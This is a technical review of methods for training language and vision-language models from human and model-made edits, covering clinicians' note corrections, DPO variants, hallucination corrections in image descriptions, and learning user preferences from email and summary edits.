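In a word count, a model trained on both the drafts and the edited versions used 5.4 percent fewer of the words that editors had removed than a model fine-tuned only on the edited versions. It also used 7.4 percent fewer of the words that editors had added, possibly because the loss reinforces incomplete drafts. However, it produced 6.8 percent more of the medical concepts that editors had added.

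Training on edits alone lowered the ROUGE-1 score on the older notes from 36.07 to 34.27. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some earlier ability while learning from new data. The new conversations were longer than the older ones, and software had transcribed them. Yao and colleagues reduced the forgetting with replay, adding one older example for every two new ones. In the best version, they also ran the model on the older examples and applied the same training loss to the drafts it produced. This brought the score on the older notes back up to 36.26 and raised the score on the edited notes to 60.43.

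Plain replay raised the score on edited notes by 1.80 points, about three times as much as adding the drafts of the edited notes did. The replayed notes were original labels that the model had already trained on, so they gave it no new information. They may have helped by keeping it from overfitting to 1,279 short examples.

Yao and colleagues give no score for the starting model on the edited notes. Clinicians had made those notes by editing its drafts, so the comparison would have been unfair. On average, edits made up only 6.17 percent of the tokens in the edited notes, so the original drafts would probably have scored well above 60. By this measure, the trained models' notes were further from the editors' text than the drafts had been. This may be partly because the test settings required at least ten tokens of output, while many real entries are shorter. The table shows which kind of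 training worked best, but not whether any of it would have saved the clinicians work.

Privacy rules also prevented human judges from reading the edited notes. GPT-4 ranked 500 examples from each dataset and placed models trained with the drafts higher on both. Two medical students rated 25 examples from the older dataset, and their ratings agreed with GPT-4's ranking.

### Why DPO did worse

Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on the edit pairs with DPO and compared the results with those from their own loss. Reward accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs in which the trained model favours the edited version over the draft more than the starting model did.

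| Training | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited versions | 36.8% | 38.1 | 20.3 | 29.2 |
| Edited versions and drafts | 59.1% | 39.4 | 21.5 | 32.0 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 48.4% | 37.9 | 21.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 53.2% | 37.2 | 19.1 | 29.1 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that DPO does better than plain fine-tuning but worse than their method. Their results only partly support the first claim. With β at 0.1, DPO scored higher than plain fine-tuning on ROUGE-2 and METEOR but slightly lower on ROUGE-1, and with β at 0.5 it scored lower on all three. Plain fine-tuning also had low reward accuracy, favouring the draft over the edited version in nearly two thirds of test pairs. Berger and colleagues found much the same for Russian post-edits.

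The explanation that Yao and colleagues offer is that DPO penalises the entire draft, although most of its words also appear in the edited version. That is not quite right, because the words before the first change cancel out, as in the example of the Monday meeting. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a more exact account. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the two texts. After one small DPO step,

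$$\Delta \log \pi(y_{\text{new}}) \approx C\big(\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 - g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_{\text{old}}) \approx C\big(g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}} - \lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size. The product $g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}$ is large when a change that makes one text more likely does the same for the other, as happens when they share many words. Suppose the squared lengths are 10 for the edited version and 14 for the draft, and the product is 11. The edited version's log-probability then falls by $C$ and the draft's by $3C$. The gap between them widens, as DPO intends, yet the model has become less likely to write the edited version. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports such a fall in practice, with preferred answers in a test set becoming less likely on average after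 DPO.

Yao and colleagues' loss avoids this because it includes a term that directly raises the probability of the edited version. That term alone may account for part of the loss's advantage, so a fairer comparison would have added it to DPO too. DPO's reward accuracy stayed close to 50 percent, which means the model barely learned to tell edited versions from drafts in new examples. More pairs or better tuning might have helped. Yao and colleagues suggest restricting the rejected side of DPO to the removed words, which resembles the segment weighting that other researchers use for corrected image descriptions.

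### Notes written from scratch, treated as edits

Edits by clinicians are scarce, but the older dataset holds tens of thousands of notes that people wrote without seeing a draft. Yao and colleagues turn these into what they call imitation edits. They run the model on each excerpt, align its draft with the human note, and train as though somebody had edited the draft into the note. The human notes are original labels, so the experiment shows how much the model's drafts can add to training on those labels when nobody has corrected the drafts.

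On average, 45.59 percent of the tokens in an independently written note count as changed, compared with 6.17 percent for real edits. Many of the differences in independently written notes only reword the same fact, and penalising them would teach the model to avoid good wording.

Two filters reduce the problem. The first applies the penalty only where at least two consecutive draft tokens have no match, because single mismatches are often punctuation or plural endings. In the aspirin example, the penalty would still apply to "takes one" but no longer to "daily". It would also not apply to a wrong dose that differs in a single token. The second filter discards any example in which more than 60 percent of the draft's tokens have no match. Together, the filters lowered the share of changed tokens to 19.07 percent and removed 21.38 percent of the data. The share of changed tokens was still three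 times as high as for real edits.

Yao and colleagues first applied the method to notes on which the model had already trained. More fine-tuning on the notes alone lowered ROUGE-1 from 36.07 to 35.77. Adding the model's own drafts gave 36.16, and training on the drafts alone gave 37.39, the best result. The notes contained nothing new for the model, so the gain of 1.32 points must come from comparing them with the drafts. This result isolates the value of the comparison better than any other in the paper, and it required no additional human work.

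To get unseen data, Yao and colleagues took 3,000 summaries from each of three test sets, used them as imitation edits for training, and tested on the rest. Two of the sets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, contain news articles. Each XSum summary is a single sentence. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Data | Before | Human summaries | Human summaries and drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 36.01 | 36.09 | 36.57 |
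| CNN/Daily Mail | 36.44 | 36.97 | 37.59 |
| XSum | 17.40 | 26.56 | 27.03 |

The drafts added 0.48, 0.62 and 0.47 points, about the same as the 0.62 points they added with real edits. On patient visits, though, plain fine-tuning had lowered the UMLS-F1 score from 58.15 to 57.55, and adding the drafts only brought it back to 58.12.

The XSum experiment also reproduced the forgetting on a larger scale. The model had learned from CNN/Daily Mail, and fine-tuning it on XSum lowered its CNN/Daily Mail score from 36.24 to 26.02. With the drafts, the score fell to 28.64. Replay with drafts raised it to 37.71 but lowered the XSum score by about one point.

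Yao and colleagues' loss evidently works better on independently written pairs than DPO did in the earlier experiments, perhaps because of the filters and because it always rewards the human text directly. The similar gains do not show that real and imitation edits are interchangeable, because the two experiments used different conversations, amounts of data and references, and nobody wrote fresh notes for the conversations whose drafts the clinicians had edited. Yao and colleagues also say that their results are not enough to conclude that imitation edits can replace human ones.

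### Errors and personal taste

Sequence alignment shows which words an editor changed but not why. Yao and colleagues point out that error corrections are suitable for improving the model for everyone, whereas changes of taste belong in a version for that user. Their data do not separate the two, and with seven physicians in the training set, one physician's habits can account for a good part of the data. The published scores do not distinguish between physicians whose notes were in the training set and those whose notes were not. Editors may also add facts that never came up in the conversation, which is one reason *Actionable Feedback* warns about unsuitable edits.

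In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning, DPO and other methods for a related task, drafting replies to patients' messages. They found considerable uncertainty about what a clinician would write, and concluded that models need to adapt to individual clinicians' preferences.

### Evidence from larger models

Yao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters. Fine-tuning on the edited versions raised its ROUGE-1 score on edited notes from 40.48 to 64.28. Adding the drafts lowered the score to 63.47, but adding both the drafts and replay raised it to 64.71. The clinicians had edited T5-small's drafts, so the penalty fell on words that T5-large might never have written. The 23.8-point gain from fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the test notes were edited from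 T5-small's drafts too, and T5-large may mainly have learned to write like T5-small.

*SYNFAC-EDIT* tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and on Llama 2 with 7 billion, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of human editors. The task was to summarise hospital records as discharge instructions. In one setup, the editor model added false information to a human-written summary or removed important facts from it, and training favoured the original. With GPT-4's edits, ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared word sequence, rose on Llama 2 from 38.03 to 40.47 with DPO and 40.50 with Yao and colleagues' loss. On GPT-2, it rose from 34.51 to 37.35 and 38.55, respectively. Two medical students compared 50 summaries for factual accuracy. They preferred Llama 2's summaries to those of the model with only standard fine-tuning in 60 percent of cases after DPO and 74 percent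 after training with Yao and colleagues' loss.

GPT-3.5 rewrote much more of each summary, and neither method was consistently better with its edits. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to alignment, which becomes less reliable when an edit replaces whole sentences.

In the other setup, which is closer to what clinicians do, the editor model edited a weak model's draft to improve it. On Llama 2, training on these pairs did much worse than plain fine-tuning. Poor edits may be part of the reason. In a small check, a doctor and two medical students preferred GPT-4's edited version to the draft in only 27 percent of cases. The setup that succeeded on Llama 2 therefore used good human summaries and deliberately damaged copies of them, with no corrections of a model's output.

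No study appears to have tested Yao and colleagues' loss on clinicians' real edits with a model larger than T5-large. *Actionable Feedback*, also partly from Abridge, trains models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but it uses simulated edits and leaves the drafts out of the loss. Outside medicine, *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) likewise trains the model only on the corrected stretch of text, and it leaves a comparison with DPO to future work.

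## Corrections of false statements in image descriptions

Researchers can ask annotators to correct only the factual errors in image descriptions, whereas clinicians edit drafts for many reasons. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *RLHF-V*, at a time when vision-language models often described things that were not in the picture, an error called hallucination. Even GPT-4V, then the strongest such model, made obvious false statements in 45.9 percent of the answers they checked. The models in the study are long out of date, and other models now do most of the annotators' work.

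### Why correct one answer instead of ranking two

RLHF normally starts from rankings, in which an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. Yu and colleagues sort the differences between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

Here $Y_p$ is what people care about, such as truth, $Y_s$ is any superficial pattern that happens to go with it, such as a favourite word, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. A model that learns $Y_s$ picks up an unwanted habit, and the more $Y_n$ there is, the more examples the model needs.

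Suppose a photo shows a man cycling past two parked cars. One answer reads, "A man rides past three parked cars," and another reads, "Two cars stand on the street while a woman cycles by." Each contains one error, so annotators may disagree about which is better. The two answers differ in most of their words, and neither ranking shows which words are wrong. If an annotator instead corrects the first answer by changing "three" to "two", the original and corrected answers differ only in that word, and the corrected one is entirely true.

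Corrections can still contain superficial patterns. If annotators often fix a false sentence by deleting it, the preferred answer tends to mention fewer things, and a model can learn to leave things out.

Yu and colleagues had annotators correct about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41 percent concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 17 percent numbers.

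### Extra weight for the corrected words

Dense DPO, the variant that Yu and colleagues introduced, replaces the log-probability of a whole answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|.$$

The input $x$ is now an image and a prompt, $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, and $y_c$ is the set of corrected ones. Yu and colleagues set the weight $\gamma$ to 5. Dividing by $N$ keeps length alone from changing an answer's score. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same, so the method applies the idea behind the token-level losses on clinicians' edits to preference pairs.

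If an answer has 60 unchanged and 4 corrected tokens, all weighted equally, the corrected tokens make up 4/64, or 6.25 percent, of the score. If each corrected token instead has a weight of 5, they make up 20/80, or 25 percent.

The weighting changes less than these percentages suggest. In ordinary DPO, the words before the first correction cancel, so training already concentrates on the corrected words and the text after them.

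### Where the improvement came from

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large public dataset of questions about images with short answers written by people. They stopped cropping the training images at random, because cropping can cut out an object that the accompanying text mentions.

To test the result, annotators marked the false statements in each model's answers to 146 prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one false statement, overall and for three types of error.

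| Training | Any | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, no further training | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Question answering only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Question answering, then corrections with plain DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Question answering, then corrections with dense DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Half of the total fall, 9.6 of 19.2 points, came from training on question answering alone. The answers in VQAv2 are original human labels, so they contributed as much to the fall as the corrections did, although there were far more labels than corrections. Question answering made the model better with numbers but not with objects or positions, where the whole gain came from the corrections. The table doesn't include a model trained on the corrections without question answering first, so the split might not be even if the order were reversed.

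The 34.8 percent reduction in the hallucination rate given in the paper's abstract is the relative fall for objects only, from 33.6 to 21.9 percent. The rate for false statements of any kind fell by 26 percent in relative terms, and the corrections lowered it by 15 percent from its level after question-answering training.

The weighting made little difference. With plain DPO, 84 of the 146 answers contained a false statement, compared with 81 with dense DPO. Dense DPO produced fewer errors about positions but more about numbers, which looks like chance. Random cropping mattered more, since restoring it raised the overall share of answers with a false statement to 59.6 percent. The corrections lowered the count from 95 answers to 81, which would be within the range of chance if the two models had answered separate sets of prompts. The drop in object errors, from 50 answers to 32, is more convincing.

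Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on new text in place of corrections, using 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with a false statement rose back to 75.3 percent. They attribute this to the model learning to give more detail than it could see. Editing a model's own answer avoids this problem because the edited answer has roughly the level of detail the model already gives. But the training objective changed along with the text, and the study did not include a model fine-tuned on the corrected answers alone, so it does not show how much keeping the model's draft helped.

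### Two hundred corrections against two thousand rankings

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues trained on 2,200 human preferences about false statements, taken from the LLaVA-RLHF project. About 200 corrections were enough to reach a similar hallucination rate. They attribute this to the corrections' clearer labels and direct feedback on false segments.

Besides the type of feedback, the two datasets differ in their images, prompts and annotators, and in which model wrote the answers. The corrections addressed mistakes in Muffin's own answers, while the rankings compared answers from another model. The comparison also counts examples instead of annotation hours. Finding and rewriting two or three false segments in a 64-word answer must take longer than choosing between two answers, although probably not ten times as long. A cleaner experiment would have two groups of annotators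 work on the same Muffin answers for the same number of hours, one correcting them and the other ranking them.

Another result in the paper suggests that the source of the answers matters. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to a different model, LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9 percent in relative terms.

### When models supply the feedback

Members of the same team soon replaced the human annotators with models. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a model write several answers to the same prompt, changing only the random seed. A language model splits each answer into single claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20. A vision-language model answers the questions, and the answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. People agreed with 96.7 percent of the resulting pairs,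 compared with 66.7 percent when the model graded whole answers.

This method returns to ranking but addresses the original objection to it. Both answers come from the same model under the same settings, so they tend to share a style, and the claim-by-claim check makes the choice less ambiguous. The table shows the team's results from training LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of pairs for the same prompts. The first score is the percentage of image descriptions that mention an object not in the picture, and the second is accuracy on yes-or-no questions from AMBER, a benchmark for hallucination.

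| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | False objects | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| Human correction | Other models' answer | 28.5 | 76.4 |
| Human correction | LLaVA 1.5's answer | 25.7 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5's answer | LLaVA 1.5's answer | 10.1 | 80.1 |

The model-made feedback won by a wide margin, but the experiment does not show that models judge images better than people do. The answers in the public version of the human dataset come from five models other than LLaVA 1.5, and Yu and colleagues point out in *RLAIF-V* that those models tend to make different mistakes from LLaVA 1.5. In the third row, the rejected answer does come from LLaVA 1.5, but the human text is not a correction of it. The two differ throughout, like the independently written pairs on which DPO did badly in translation. Nobody corrected LLaVA 1.5's own answers by hand, which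 would have been necessary to test human corrections on equal terms.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, used GPT-4V instead of people to make the corrections. It scored each sentence of the model's answer for accuracy and rewrote the false ones with as few changes as possible. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO works poorly even with good corrections if the model would hardly ever have written them. The gradient from each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a relative gain of 30 in log-probability reduces it to about 0.05. A correction that started out extremely unlikely may therefore still be too unlikely for the model to produce when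 learning from that pair has almost stopped.

Their remedy is to first fine-tune the model on the corrected answers and reference answers, then run DPO. With 4,800 examples, this beat the previous best method, which had used 16,000, on two hallucination benchmarks. Berger and colleagues use the same order in their two-stage training on post-edits, and most of their gain came from the first stage.

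Corrections from models need checking too. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, took 8,386 pairs from an earlier project in which a model had rewritten false sentences. They asked two other models whether each rewrite was a real improvement, and a pair passed if either judge approved. The judges rejected 568 pairs without worked examples in their instructions and 1,254 with two. No person checked which figure was more accurate.

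Alqahtani and colleagues also required a larger gap between the two answers when the error was more serious. This did not consistently improve on plain DPO with the unfiltered pairs. The share of AMBER descriptions with a false statement fell from 35.9 percent to 25.2 percent with plain DPO, and to 25.5 and 26.9 percent with the two versions that added judging and severity. Severity may have mattered so little because of the chosen settings. Even for the worst errors, the extra gap shifts the number inside $\sigma$ by only 0.05, which raises the pair's initial weight in training from 0.50 to 0.51.

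Some newer methods use no outside corrector. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), the model rewrites its own answer after a verification step, then adds missing details without mentioning objects it has already found to be false. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) describes a set of 7,000 pairs built with an image generator and a judge model.

### Fewer errors or fewer statements

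A model can lower its hallucination rate by describing less. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of the reported progress comes from this, using four public versions of LLaVA 1.5 trained on preferences. All four named fewer of the objects present in the images than the original model did. Without further training, Lee then raised the original model's probability of ending its answer until it named as few of these objects as each trained version. In three of the four cases, this early stopping reproduced 58 to 86 percent of the reduction in false mentions.

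In descriptions by the *RLAIF-V* model, one of the three, 3.4 percent of object mentions were false, compared with 14.4 percent for the original model. But the original model reached 7.6 percent just by ending its descriptions early. The trained model's descriptions were slightly longer than the original's, averaging 93 words instead of 90, but named fewer kinds of object, 2.2 instead of 3.2. On AMBER, where the trained model lost little coverage, ending descriptions early explained only 20 percent of its gain.

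The gap between 10.1 and 28.5 percent in the earlier table may therefore partly reflect how many objects each model named. The model-made feedback also gave better results on the yes-or-no questions, so omission is unlikely to explain the whole gap. None of Lee's four models was trained on human corrections, so it is unclear whether those have the same side effect, though there are hints that they do. After training on the corrections, Muffin's score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 on a benchmark graded by GPT-4, although its score for informativeness on another test rose.

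In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the problem by giving feedback on each part of a sentence during reinforcement learning. A part that names an object not in the image receives a penalty, and one that names no checkable object receives a small penalty. A part that names only objects in the image receives a reward, which is larger for objects the answer has not mentioned before. Each reward or penalty affects only the words in that part, so an error at the end of an answer does not count against a true statement at the start.

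They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a score that combines accuracy and coverage. On AMBER, the score rose from 76.5 to 82.8. Almost all of the gain came from coverage, which rose from 64.0 to 73.2 percent, while the share of false mentions fell only from 4.9 to 4.8 percent. GRPO, a common method that gives each whole answer a single reward, lowered the combined score to 69.9 with the same object labels. The method from Yang and colleagues, run with a different model as corrector, lowered it to 67.8, while plain DPO raised it slightly to 77.7.

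Fine-grained feedback made a large difference here, whereas the weight of 5 in dense DPO hardly mattered. This is probably because a single reward for a whole answer doesn't show where the error is, while the changed words in an edit pair already do. Researchers still continue to refine how pairs are weighted. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) goes further than dense DPO by counting only the tokens that describe the edited detail in one part of its loss, and *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) adds separate terms for the key span of an answer and for individual tokens.

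### What people still contribute

In these newer methods, people mostly check samples of what models produce. For the 5,000 images that Long and colleagues used in training, a model recorded whether each of 160 kinds of object was present. People then checked 30 random images for each kind, and the team revised the instructions and drew new samples until a sample had no errors. This test is fairly loose, because a kind of object with 5 percent of its labels wrong would still have about a one in five chance of passing each round.

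The human corrections from 2023 are also still used. In *RLAIF-V*, adding them to the model-made feedback reduced false objects further, so the two sources were not interchangeable. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 2,000 of the human-corrected pairs. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, is much newer than the models whose answers people had corrected. The method makes the model's internal representation of its own answer more like its representation of the corrected answer and less like its representations of rejected answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's share of false object mentions on AMBER fell from 5.9 to 2.9 percent. The method also trains the model to represent an image consistently when parts of it are hidden, so the corrections account for only some of that improvement.

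## User edits to emails and summaries: label, preference or cost

The annotators who corrected image descriptions had instructions to fix factual errors. Someone who edits an AI-drafted email just wants to send it. A change may fix a mistake, suit the writer's taste or both, and nobody records the reason. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues tried to infer the reason from the edits and put it into the model's prompt. Misra and colleagues later used the same kind of data to train the model itself.

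### Describing a user's preferences in words

Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, does not change the model's parameters. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". CIPHER stores this description with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it finds up to five similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores the description it used for that draft. Users can read and correct these descriptions. A company using CIPHER also avoids fine-tuning a model for each person, which would be expensive and could undo earlier safety testing.

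In the main experiment, GPT-4 played both the writing assistant and the user. The simulated user had a hidden preference for each type of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages or, for personal problems, an informal email with no closing. The table gives the total number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
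| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Past drafts and edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, documents matched with MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, documents matched with BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER cut edits by 31 percent on summaries and 73 percent on emails, but those figures come from two versions of the method, which use different models to judge how similar documents are. The version that did best on summaries cut email edits by 68 percent. Using a single description of the user's preferences for every document made the summaries worse than no learning, presumably because a preference for bullet points doesn't suit a children's story.

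The inferred descriptions were often wrong. In the version with the fewest email edits, the description was closest to the correct preference, out of four, only 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hidden preferences in this benchmark overlap. Most of the summary preferences are for something short, for example, so a wrong description can still lead to an acceptable draft.

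Three people also edited a small sample of summaries to fit a stated preference, without knowing which method had produced each one. They made 211 changes on average to CIPHER's summaries and left 60 percent of them unchanged. For summaries written with the true preference, they made 98 changes on average and left 77 percent unchanged. But the researchers had given them the preference, so the check provides little evidence of how well CIPHER infers what people want for themselves.

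### A target, a pair and a number

Misra and colleagues consider three uses of each edit in training: as a target for supervised fine-tuning, as a preference pair for DPO, and as a cost, equal to the size of the edit, that the model is trained to reduce.

They measure size by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Suppose the office worker receives the draft "The Monday meeting is at 2 pm in room 12" and sends "Monday meeting is at 3 pm in room 12 thanks". The worker deleted "The", replaced "2" with "3" and inserted "thanks", so the distance, counted in words, is 3. Dividing by the draft's ten words gives a cost of 0.3. Only the change from "2" to "3" prevents people from arriving at the wrong time, but each change adds the same amount to the cost.

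A cost tells the model nothing about what the user wrote instead. It can still be useful because a second model can learn to predict it for drafts that no user has seen. Training then looks for a model $\pi$ that makes the average of

$$f(x,y) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

as small as possible, where $f(x,y)$ is the predicted cost of draft $y$ and the other term discourages large departures from the original model. Since a cost model can be far too optimistic about unfamiliar drafts, the version that Misra and colleagues analyse uses the highest prediction among all the cost models that fit the data. They consider this impractical to compute in general and never ran it, so their experiments do not include a model trained on the cost.

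### How far one edit gets

The theory describes a user by the probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$ of turning draft $y$ into $y'$. Its central assumption is the balance equation,

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\star$ is the ideal model, the one that best balances low edit costs against staying close to the original model. If the ideal model is four times as likely to write one text as another, the user must be four times as likely to edit the second into the first as the reverse. The equation also justifies DPO, which assumes that people's choices between two answers follow a particular smooth curve.

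Suppose a model can write only a formal or an informal version of an email. The ideal model writes the informal one 80 percent of the time, but the current model does so 10 percent of the time. If the user changes a formal email to an informal one with probability 0.2, then by the balance equation the reverse change has probability 0.05. After editing, 27.5 percent of the emails are informal. The distance to the ideal, measured as the share of probability that would have to move, has fallen from 0.7 to 0.525, so 75 percent of it remains.

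Misra and colleagues prove that if a user turns any draft into the best answer with a probability of at least $\gamma$, editing leaves at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the distance to the ideal. That is at most 20 percent for a user with $\gamma = 0.8$ and at most 80 percent for one with $\gamma = 0.2$. The second user would need eight rounds of editing to guarantee as much as the first does in one. The rounds can include retraining. In an appendix, they analyse a method that repeatedly trains a model on edited texts and collects fresh edits to its new drafts, and they show that the method's average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

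Both assumptions are strong. The ideal model gives some probability to any text the original model might write, so the balance equation requires users to occasionally change a correct meeting time back to a wrong one. The best answer is also a single exact text, and two careful editors seldom produce identical emails. For ordinary writing, $\gamma$ is therefore probably close to zero, where the result guarantees almost nothing. The theory is more useful for predicting which signal degrades when users fix only part of a draft.

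### Which signal works when

Supervised fine-tuning imitates the edited texts, so more data cannot make the model better than those texts. In Misra and colleagues' first theorem, the error that remains with unlimited data has a bound of order $(1-\gamma)D$, where $D$ is the original model's distance from the ideal. Imitation therefore works best if users fix nearly everything or the original model was already almost right.

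The result for DPO does not depend on $\gamma$. With enough pairs, the error can become as small as desired even if the edits are partial. This requires that the balance equation hold and that the pairs cover the differences that matter. If users never receive a draft with a certain fault, the model cannot learn to avoid that fault from their edits.

Learning from the cost works without the balance equation, but it requires an original model that already writes near-ideal answers reasonably often and a cost that is simple to predict. It would work well for a user who mainly dislikes long emails, because length predicts most of the editing.

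### Users who fix everything and users who fix a part

Misra and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. Another language model, Qwen3 32B, played the user. A strong user edited each draft to satisfy every hidden preference for that type of document, while a weak user edited it to satisfy only some of them. Each trained model then wrote 200 new texts, and the strong user edited all of them. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

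| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Both losses together | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Bandit choosing among the three | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

On summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered the cost by 43 percent with complete edits but hardly at all with partial ones. This fits the theory, although the result with partial edits varied widely between the three runs. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user, the same fine-tuning on partial edits lowered the cost by 10 percent.

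On emails, DPO did equally well with both kinds of edits, as predicted. But on summaries, DPO with complete edits made the model worse than no training, which the theory does not explain. Complete edits probably change more of the text, which makes the pairs more like the independently written ones on which DPO failed in earlier studies. Some of the DPO summaries must also have been too short, since the cost was 1.079 and the number of changes can exceed the number of words in a draft only if the edited version is longer. Others ran on and repeated themselves. Misra and colleagues cut off such repetitions for every method before measuring.

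Adding the two losses lowered the cost of summaries by 78 percent with complete edits and 62 percent with partial ones. Yao and colleagues' loss for clinicians' notes combines the same two aims. On emails with partial edits, however, adding the losses lowered the cost almost not at all, while DPO alone cut it by about a third. Misra and colleagues suspect they weighted the supervised loss too heavily or too lightly. They chose the weight by how well the model predicted 200 held-out edits. If those edits also came from the weak user, this would have favoured a model that imitates half-finished edits.

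None of the models in the table learned from summaries the simulated user wrote from scratch, although Qwen could easily have produced them. The experiment therefore compares ways of using corrections but does not test whether original labels would have done better.

### Letting the costs choose the model

Since no method won everywhere, Misra and colleagues also let the edit costs decide which trained model to use. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options while learning how good each one is. Theirs starts by using each model once. In round $t$, it then picks the model with the lowest value of

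$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has used that model and $C$ is the total edit cost so far. The second term favours models with few trials, because a bad average from a few drafts may be bad luck.

Suppose that after 100 rounds, the algorithm has used model A 60 times, with an average of 40 changes per draft, and model B 20 times, with an average of 70. Misra and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 150. In round 101, A scores $40 - 41.6 = -1.6$ and B scores $70 - 72.1 = -2.1$, so the algorithm tries B again despite its worse average. If B does badly again, its average rises and the term subtracted from it shrinks.

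The bandit was never the best method in the table, which is unsurprising because it has to spend some rounds on the weaker models. Its advantage is that it avoids the worst choice. On the averages in the table, it was never more than 0.084 behind the best method, compared with 0.150 for the combined loss. By Misra and colleagues' measure of the worst gap, the two were practically tied, at 0.159 and 0.161. The results are also noisy. On emails with complete edits, the bandit had a higher cost than any of the three models it was choosing among, which could not happen over enough rounds.

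### Simulated users and real ones

A language model is a convenient stand-in for a user, but it edits differently. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit drafts directly, it changed every one, even those that already satisfied the preference, so they had to add a step in which GPT-4 first decided whether to edit. In Misra and colleagues' experiment, Qwen, a larger model than the one being trained, partly wrote the edited texts. Some of the gain may come from learning to write like Qwen, which raises the score because Qwen is also the judge. The main results held up when a Llama model served as the test user instead, which makes this less of a worry but doesn't show how people would react.

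People seem to edit much less. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues and then edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of those changes were small.

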